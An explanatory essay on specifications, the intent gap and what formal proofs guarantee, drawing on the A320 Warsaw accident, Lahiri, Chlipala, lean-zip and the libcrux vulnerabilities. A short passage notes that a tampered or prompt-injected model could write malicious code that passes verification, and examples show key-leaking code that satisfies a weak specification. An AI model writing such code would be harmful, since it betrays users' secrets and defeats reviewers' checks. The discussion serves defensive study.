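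spoilers unlocked ⟺ both main landing legs compressed, or the wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots

reversers unlocked ⟺ both main landing legs compressed

A leg needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress. The wheel brakes had a separate rule, which also required the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough.

After hearing warnings of sudden changes in the wind, the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

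| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right main wheels touch down |
| 3 | 1,028 | The nose wheels touch down |
| 4 | 1,113 | The pilots select full reverse thrust, but the reversers stay locked |
| 9 | 1,525 | The left main wheels touch down, and the spoilers and reversers unlock |
| About 13 | About 1,830 | The wheel brakes start to work |
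| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The pilots thought the wheels on both sides had touched down, and they had no way to override the lock. By the time the left wheels touched down, they had 1,275 metres of runway left, which wasn't enough.

The automatic systems had followed their rules. Daniel Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, reduces the problem to three statements:

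| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Specification | The braking systems are locked exactly when the wheels aren't turning |
| Assumption | The aircraft is in the air exactly when the wheels aren't turning |
| Requirement | The braking systems are locked exactly when the aircraft is in the air |

The requirement follows logically from the other two statements. But on a wet runway, tyres can slide over the water without turning (aquaplaning). The assumption is then false, and the systems may treat an aircraft on the ground as if it were flying.

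This version is useful for teaching, but the accident report's measurements suggest the failure was more complicated. During the first nine seconds, the left wheels were not firmly on the ground, so the rules would have kept the spoilers and reversers locked even on a dry runway. Water mattered more later, when it reduced braking, and the report found clear signs of aquaplaning near the end of the runway. The first assumption to fail was that a landed aircraft has its weight on both main legs or its wheels turning on both sides.

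The software was not the only cause. The Polish investigators ranked the crew's decisions first, because the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. They listed the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. According to a summary from the University of Bielefeld, Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin later identified further causes that the investigators had described but not listed. Ladkin also rewrote the crew manual's account of the braking system in formal notation, which helped to reveal ambiguities and omissions.

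A tester who checked the lock against its written rules with every combination of sensor readings would have found no fault. To find this kind of error, someone has to question the assumptions. Van Lamsweerde describes a method that starts by supposing an assumption is false and asking what could make it so. For the A320, engineers would ask how an aircraft could be on the runway without weight on both legs or turning wheels on both sides. They might answer with aquaplaning, a landing on one side, or a speed so high that the wings still carry much of the weight. They would then estimate how likely and how serious each case is, and change the specification where necessary.

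### Correct software that causes harm

Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of software-controlled systems, has long argued that software can meet its specification and still cause harm. Mary Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells one of Leveson's examples, from 1986. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, partly by adding a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction. If a fault occurred, the computer had to leave all "controlled variables" as they were.

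The engineers wanted the "controlled variables", by which they meant the temperature and pressure, to stay the same if a fault occurred. The programmers thought the term meant the software's own settings, such as valve positions. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the computer left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

Zave and Jackson's framework guards against such misunderstandings with "designations", informal descriptions of what each basic term in a specification refers to in the world. If the engineers had written one for "controlled variable", the programmers would probably have noticed the disagreement. A separate requirement that the reactor stay below a maximum temperature would also have helped, because holding the valve open obviously puts that at risk.

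In 2008, Daniel Jackson recalls, the computing staff at his laboratory told him they had easily broken his password, "sergeantpepper1967". The program that set passwords had a limit of eight characters and silently discarded the rest, leaving "sergeant". A specification with an eight-character limit allows this, but people who choose long passwords expect the extra characters to count.

### Requests with two readings

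These failures involve assumptions about the world, but a request can also be unclear about the result itself. The intent gap is the difference between what a person wants and what their request or specification says. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, extends the term to cover the whole gap between what a user means and what the program does. Lahiri argues that AI widens this gap, partly because its code looks right even when it isn't.

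One of Lahiri's examples is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically choose the first meaning without asking.

Lahiri's remedy, intent formalization, is to have AI translate informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. A single test or a postcondition would settle which result the user wants. For a user who wants [1, 3, 4], Lahiri proposes the postcondition that the result must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input and no other numbers.

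That excludes [1, 2, 3, 4] but allows [4, 3, 1, 1], because neither part limits the order of the result or how often a number may appear in it. The example resolves the ambiguity Lahiri meant it to resolve, but leaves order and repetition ambiguous.

### How to test a specification

Experts make this kind of mistake too. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required the result to have no repeated elements, and for every x:

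x is in the result ⟹ x is in both lists

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty result contains nothing that could break the rule. The arrow has to work in both directions:

x is in the result ⟺ x is in both lists

An automatic check found the error. It measured two properties, which Lahiri calls soundness and completeness. A sound specification accepts every correct result, and a complete one rejects every incorrect result. The check starts with examples whose correct answers are known, then changes those answers to make wrong ones:

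completeness = wrong answers rejected ÷ wrong answers tried

Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the right answer is [2, 3]. Both versions of the specification accept it, so both are sound on this example. Four wrong answers show the difference:

| Wrong answer | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 2] | Rejects | Rejects |
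| [2, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness | 50% | 100% |

The method doesn't need the function to be written first, so a team can check a specification before asking an agent for code. In Lahiri's evaluation, it also found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with copying errors. But the score depends on the examples and the wrong answers. Lahiri notes that the wrong answers should resemble mistakes that people and AI models make, and that only the user can decide whether a specification is right.

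The check also has the same limits as the observer. If we apply it to `upload` by altering the stored file and the returned checksum, the specification rejects every alteration and scores 100%, but it still permits version B.

### Asking about the cases where programs disagree

Since only the user knows what they want, Lahiri suggests asking them, but with as few questions as possible. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, then shows the user a test and asks whether the expected result is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with a yes or no answer.

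For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder might first propose that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user agrees. It then proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, so TiCoder drops the candidate programs that keep repeated elements. The user makes the request more precise without reading any code or writing a formula.

In a controlled study of TiCoder, fifteen professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort when using it. This is a large improvement from answering a few yes-or-no questions, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

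Like Monperrus's test for ambiguity, which compares independent implementations, TiCoder relies on disagreement between candidate programs, so it has a similar weakness. If every candidate reflects the same misreading of the request, there is no disagreement to ask about. TiCoder also compares only outputs, so it wouldn't ask about a candidate for `upload` that logs the key.

### Translating a whole description

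*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) tries to turn a complete description into a formal specification. It first has a language model write an outline that refers to parts not yet defined, then defines those parts one at a time.

In one task, some cells of a rectangular grid contain walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must decide whether a single bomb can destroy them all. In Expecto's outline, a yes answer must give a valid bomb position that clears every wall, and a no answer is correct only if no such position exists. Expecto defines "valid position" and "clears every wall" later.

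Expecto checks each step against examples from the user. In the grid task, the example is a one-cell grid containing a wall, and the correct answer places the bomb at position (1, 1). Suppose the model defines valid positions by counting from 0, as programmers often do. The only valid position is then (0, 0), so the specification rejects the correct answer regardless of how "clears every wall" is defined. Expecto can therefore find this mistake before defining that phrase.

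Lee and Heo tested Expecto on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and APPS, and on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java software. They use "sound" and "complete" for specifications in the opposite senses to Lahiri, so the table uses neither word.

| Tasks | Number | Accepts right results and rejects wrong ones | Accepts right results but is too weak | Rejects some right results |
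|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 103 | 42 | 19 |
| APPS | 127 | 59 | 51 | 17 |
| Defects4J | 501 | 42 | 401 | 58 |

Expecto did better than an earlier tool, NL2Postcond, which produced at most 86, 24 and 14 fully successful specifications on the three sets. But Lee and Heo's standard for success was fairly low. On the programming problems, a specification had to accept every correct result it was tested on, but it only had to reject more than half of the wrong ones. On Defects4J, it had to accept the results of the passing tests and detect the bug in at least one failing test.

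Expecto failed most often by writing specifications that were too weak. On real Java software, 80% of its specifications accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug. Users who see such a specification accept all their good examples may overestimate how much it protects them. In an extreme example from NL2Postcond, the specification for a problem about whether two squares intersect required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO".

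With three examples from the user per problem, Expecto produced 59 successful specifications for APPS, compared with 40 when it checked only that each specification was consistent and not trivially true. Expecto used GPT-4.1-mini, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026. A newer model would probably do better, but it would still have to guess anything that neither the description nor the examples settled.

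### Systems that nobody can fully specify

Sometimes there may be no precise intention to translate. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds, who works on formal verification for Galois' clients, argues that most systems have no coherent specification, even an unwritten one. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels are exceptions because they have clear boundaries and people broadly agree on what they should do. Dodds suggests that once such a system has a good specification, expense is the only obstacle to verifying it. For a web browser or a word processor, nobody knows which theorem to prove.

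Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF, the document format, which has a published standard and many implementations. Users tend to blame the program that can't open a document rather than the one that created it, so PDF readers try to repair faulty files. Each reader does this slightly differently, so two readers may display the same file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois couldn't say whether most of the files were good or bad. Its finished specification didn't match how real readers behave, and it left open how they should behave.

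Dodds describes similar trouble with clients. Some supply a two-slide specification and others a 7,000-page one. When Galois finds that the software doesn't match the specification, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that the team changed that part months ago. A client may also never have considered whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour. In that case, a better translation of the client's words wouldn't help, because the client still has to decide.

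Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will verify every compiler and kernel and then get stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want." The essay still recommends writing more partial specifications, such as test cases, which are useful at once and don't require a complete theory of the system. Another example is the checker in the programming language Rust, which rules out a broad class of memory errors without anyone having to define what the program is for.

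Secrecy rules can work the same way. Nobody has a full specification of a web browser, but we can still require that one website's code not read another site's cookies. The team can settle difficult cases, such as two sites with the same owner, without first defining a web page.

A requester may also have no preference about what the specification leaves open. The essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks Claude for a website text box that converts miles to kilometres. The request doesn't settle which programming tools to use, or whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. The essay argues that the specification was precise enough if the person is happy with whatever Claude makes.

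This is reasonable when the user can see everything that matters to them. Someone who receives version B of `upload` may also be happy with it, but only because they don't know about the log.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Shaw doubts the step from the world to the specification. She says someone has to show that the specification faithfully expresses the requirement, which takes knowledge of both the world and the machine. When an agent goes directly from a prompt to running code, nobody shows this. The agent may write a specification along the way, but that specification could also misrepresent what the user meant.

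Much of the necessary knowledge is also missing from the records AI models train on. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just opened a central control room, where operators could see data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than expected, because experienced operators had been noticing problems from smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant. A specification based on the plant's data would have missed these signals, and the operators might not have thought to mention them.

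Shaw also argues that specifications are usually incomplete and change as people learn more. She proposes recording what a team knows about a program as "credentials", each with a property, its value, the degree of confidence and the source. For `upload`, some might be:

| Property | Value | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The returned checksum is correct | In every run | High | Proof |
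| The log contains the key | Must never happen | High confidence needed | Requirement |
| The log contains the key | Not in 10,000 test runs | Medium | Tests that read the log |
| Outsiders can read the log | No | Low | A colleague's recollection |

The last row is an assumption about the world. Writing it beside the proof makes it easier to see that the proof doesn't cover who can read the log. Readers can then check who has access, which may take only a few minutes.

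### Specifying only the doubtful parts

Lahiri's main reply to such doubts is that a partial specification can still prevent mistakes. People can start by formalising the parts of a request that have several plausible readings and where a wrong guess would matter, then add more for software that has to be especially reliable. The experiments with stated security requirements support this, since even short lists of rules reduced the number of flaws.

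TiCoder's questions also restore some of the check that Shaw finds missing, because someone who knows the program's purpose compares a proposed result with what they want. This comparison covers only the cases TiCoder presents, so it wouldn't have helped at Warsaw unless someone had thought to ask what should happen when only one side of the aircraft was on the ground.

Brooker (2026), a software engineer, argues that developers should keep refining and extending the specification as they see from the agent's work what they left out, rather than try to write all of it in advance. This suits software whose mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. It is riskier for software that handles secrets, because if a team discovers version B only after release, people may already have read the key in the log, and correcting the specification won't undo that.

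Brooker also points out that requirements often conflict, and that people have to settle those conflicts. When the Next.js developers disagreed about sharing cached data between users, a tool could have found the disagreement and stated the question clearly, but someone still had to choose.

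## Does a proof of correct behaviour make software secure?

A proof that a program meets even a very incomplete specification can rule out attacks that the specification's author never thought of. Chlipala (2026) argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that a specification doesn't have to mention attacks at all. Chlipala, an MIT computer science professor, also worked on the Bedrock2 proofs about leakage.

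### One forbidden behaviour

Attackers often take over a program by making it run their own code. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program sets aside memory for input but doesn't check the input's length. A long input then spills into neighbouring memory, where it may replace the program's instructions. Attackers keep inventing variations, so a list of them soon goes out of date.

Chlipala's argument avoids the need for a list:

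1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour, which Chlipala calls BAD.
2. An attacker who could run any code inside the program could make it do BAD.
3. A proof shows that the program never does BAD, whatever input it receives.
4. Therefore no input lets an attacker run any code they like.

Chlipala's example is an online service that adds positive numbers. A full specification would require the correct sum for each request, while a much weaker one might require only that every output be positive. If attackers could inject code, they could make the service return zero, which both specifications forbid. A proof that the service meets either specification therefore rules out code injection.

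Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, gives a similar example about a program that finds the shortest path through a network. We could prove that it returns the shortest path, or just a path, or merely a list of points that exist in the network. If the program had a buffer overflow, none of these would be true.

A useful specification may need to contain very little, as a recent project shows. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash under stated conditions. Claude based the specifications on the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs. An attacker who could run any code could cause a crash, so by Chlipala's argument the proofs also rule out takeovers through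 the same entry points. The proofs apply to machine code for RISC-V processors, and only to programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated version of Linux.

The project also found bugs that years of testing had missed. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took almost 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory.

### Attackers with less control

The second step of the argument assumes an attacker who can make the program do anything, but many attackers gain much less control. The doubly encoded address in vinext let visitors open the admin page but not run code. A proof that vinext always returned a well-formed page would not have kept them out. Farchi proved that transfers never change the total amount of money, but users could still spend from other people's accounts. Ruling out such attacks requires a more demanding specification.

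Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who tamper with a program's stored data, reasoning that either the data didn't matter or changing it lets the attacker break the specification. But data "matters" in this sense only if it affects something the specification covers. The log in version B of `upload` affects nothing the specification covers, although its contents matter a great deal to the owner of the key.

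### When the author is the attacker

Now suppose the attacker writes the program. This one satisfies the rule that every output must be positive:

```
def add(a, b):
    return KEY + 1
```

The key is a whole number that can't be negative, so adding 1 always gives a positive result and a proof would succeed. But anyone who uses the service could subtract 1 to recover the key, much as callers could read it from the 128-bit request identifier. Unlike an outsider, who has to make the program do something its specification forbids, a dishonest author only has to find something harmful that the specification allows.

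A stricter specification that required the right sum would reject this program, but the author could still write the key to a log or reveal it through the program's running time. Chlipala acknowledges that specification writers sometimes overlook a whole dimension of behaviour, such as timing. The 2018 essay recommends recording when each observable action happens and proving the hardware and software correct together, as Athalye later did for hardware security modules.

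AI-written code may be malicious if someone has tampered with the model or placed hidden instructions in a document it reads. Such code could exploit weaknesses in the verification tools. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) demonstrated this with five insecure programs that passed their tests and went through a verification tool's translation step without warnings.

Chlipala's argument applies better to honest mistakes. If a coding agent accidentally leaves a buffer overflow in a program, it can't complete a valid proof about how the program handles every input until it fixes the flaw.

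### The bugs outside lean-zip's proofs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a program that AI agents both wrote and verified. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. One of their main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level:

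decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent looking for bugs wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with a total of 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 attack files by hand. It found no memory errors in the application code and called the codebase one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

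This result is impressive, but the theorem above can't fully explain it. The theorem covers only files that `compress` produced, and attackers make their own. Claude credited much of the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors whatever the program is for.

A dishonest author could also write malicious code that satisfies the theorem. For example, `compress` could add the user's secret key to the end of every compressed file, and the data would still come back intact as long as `decompress` ignored the key.

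Claude found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records how large its contents are, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of billions of gigabytes crashed the program.

The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, with the extra 24 for its own records. An archive could set n to the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1:

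24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug.

The overflow didn't contradict the theorem, because it was in the runtime, which the proof assumes is correct. Chlipala's argument can't rule out attacks on the runtime unless someone extends the proof to cover it.

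### Shrinking the trusted base

Chlipala's solution is to prove the whole system correct, from the program down to the processor. Suppose a team has proved a program correct on the assumption that the processor follows its manual. If the team also proves that the processor follows the manual, it no longer has to trust the manual. The final theorem describes only the messages that enter and leave the system. If the team misunderstood an instruction in a way that affects those messages, it won't be able to combine the two proofs.

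One example, listed under 2024 in Chlipala's *Publications*, is a proof about a cryptographic server that runs without an operating system. The trusted base still includes the proof checker, but one small checker can serve many projects.

Such proofs used to take years. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one.

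Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the agents worked on the compiled program, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. That is much shorter than the proof, but still a lot to check.

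The Signal specifications explicitly require confidentiality and authentication, so the team didn't have to assume that correct outputs would guarantee secrecy. The proof relies on assumptions about the most basic cryptographic operations, and it doesn't cover the whole app or the phone that runs it. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. The agents proved both altered versions insecure, which shows that the specifications were strong enough to rule out those two bugs.

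### Thirteen vulnerabilities in partly verified libraries

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which has proved parts of it correct. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software and may benefit from such findings.

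One of the nine was in code that libcrux used when a processor lacked a particular instruction. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) explains that this code produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

Another was in how hpke-rs numbered its messages. Its encryption methods need a different number, called a nonce, for every message encrypted with the same key. The library used a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to zero after 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion. An attacker who has two messages with the same nonce may be able to read them or forge new ones. A theorem like lean-zip's, that decryption reverses encryption, would not have caught this, because the recipient can still decrypt each message correctly.

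Symbolic Software explains three of the errors in specifications and proofs in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*. (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen, which an earlier version of the same post names directly.) One concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. To save space, ML-KEM compresses some numbers to d bits. To expand a compressed number x, a program should multiply it by 3,329, divide by 2^d and round to the nearest whole number. Here, ⌊ ⌋ means "round down":

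correct formula: ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Cryspen's specification: ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

Adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The reverse step divides by 3,329, so the number to add is 1,664, but the specification added 1,664 in both steps. With d = 4, the specification expands 0 to 104 instead of 0, and 1 to 312 instead of 208.

Libcrux itself used the correct formula, so its users got the right results. Anyone who tried to prove that the code matched the specification would have found the mistake. But Cryspen had configured the proof tool to accept that part without checking it. The tool was also set to skip a proof containing the false statement that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the second module as fully verified.

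The findings are consistent with Chlipala's argument, which assumes a completed and checked proof. But they show that a customer may learn little from the word "verified". Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The companies differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and how consistently they ran the proofs.

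### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen answered in February 2026, a week after Kobeissi published the first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that Cryspen had not verified all of libcrux and that its guarantees covered only the verified modules. Users also have to trust the compiler, the proof tools and any system libraries. Bhargavan adds that Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled code is free of side channels, and asks users who worry about side channels to contact the company first.

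Bhargavan also describes nine years of experience with HACL*, the older library in which compilers introduced leaks. The team twice found bugs in the library's specifications. More often, users found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified code that supported 135,000 lines generated from verified source. Proofs that cover only part of a program can therefore still help reviewers, who can spend most of their time on the small unverified part.

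Bhargavan replied that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software disputed this, citing the three errors in specifications and proofs. Those errors refute the claim if "code" includes the specifications and proofs, but not if it means only the program that users run. Symbolic Software also complained that the reply omitted four of the six vulnerabilities known at the time, including the repeated nonces.

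Cryspen has since fixed several of the problems. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them, and Symbolic Software (2026) confirms two later fixes to a signature algorithm. Kobeissi had counted sixteen bugs across Cryspen's projects by March, according to Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (2026).

*Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2* describes about ten million runs that compared libcrux's ML-KEM code with other implementations and found no differences. This is evidence that the core algorithm is implemented correctly, but the runs didn't test the message counter in hpke-rs.

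### Whether security and correctness are the same

Researchers in secure program synthesis want AI to produce a program S, a specification φ and a proof P together. They write the goal as:

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

A proof of correctness shows that a program satisfies its specification. Some researchers hold that security and correctness are the same thing. They argue that a secure program can't have any incorrect behaviour, because attackers combine small errors that each look harmless, and that nobody would call a program with serious security holes correct.

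Lean-zip is an example of errors combining. By itself, the missing size check was a nuisance because it could crash the program. But it also let an attacker pass an enormous size to Lean's runtime and cause the buffer overflow.

Whether correctness and security are the same depends on what "correct" means. Version B of `upload` is correct but insecure if "correct" means meeting the written specification. If it means doing everything users want and nothing they would object to, version B is incorrect, but then nobody has a complete specification to prove the program against. The researchers accept that "secure" has no mathematical definition until someone decides which behaviours the user wants.

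They also hold that a security property can't be written independently of a program, because it must be defined over that program's observable behaviours. For example, "users can't read each other's files" is imprecise until someone defines what counts as a user, a file and reading in the program. The researchers therefore doubt that a library of ready-made safety properties would be very useful, although they accept that some hyperproperties make sense for many programs.

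Anthropic and Theorem's project is a partial counterexample, since it proved much the same property for 123 libraries, namely that they don't crash. But Claude still needed each library's own tests to work out which inputs and conditions to cover. Similarly, noninterference has the same formula for every program, but someone has to label each program's secrets.

This position fits the behavioural view only if observable behaviour includes everything an attacker could learn or change.

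### Deciding what to prove

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular property-based testing tool Hypothesis, is more sceptical in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Most of the criticism is about proofs involving AI models and the physical world. AI models have too many parameters for today's proof tools. A proof about the world needs a mathematical model, and someone has to show that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time working out what could go wrong and whether it would be a problem.

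One of the proposals Hatfield-Dodds criticises would require a proof that the products of DNA-synthesis machines are safe for people. Biologists don't know enough about the human body to write the specification that such a proof would need. A compression library is much easier to specify, and Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

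Hatfield-Dodds and Chlipala disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds separates the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. A proof can close only the gap between specification and implementation. Chlipala shows that a proof can make some attacks impossible even when the specification is crude, but it can't help with properties that people forgot to ask for.

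An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much those forgotten properties matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them with and without being told the rule:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
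|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

Claude missed 13 of the 21 bugs when it tried to prove the code correct without knowing which rules to prove. Once it knew the rules, it found every bug. Its proofs were informal, and no proof checker had verified them, but a checker wouldn't have supplied the missing rules.

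Newer models are better at working out the rules for themselves. In code review without the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement.

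Hatfield-Dodds has since helped develop an agent that infers properties from code and tests them. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues report in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that the agent found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas. Such tools could help people write specifications as well as check them.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are, according to Inc. Russia. The risk is greatest when the AI infers the specification from code that is already wrong. If it sees only version B of `upload`, it may conclude that the function is supposed to log the key.
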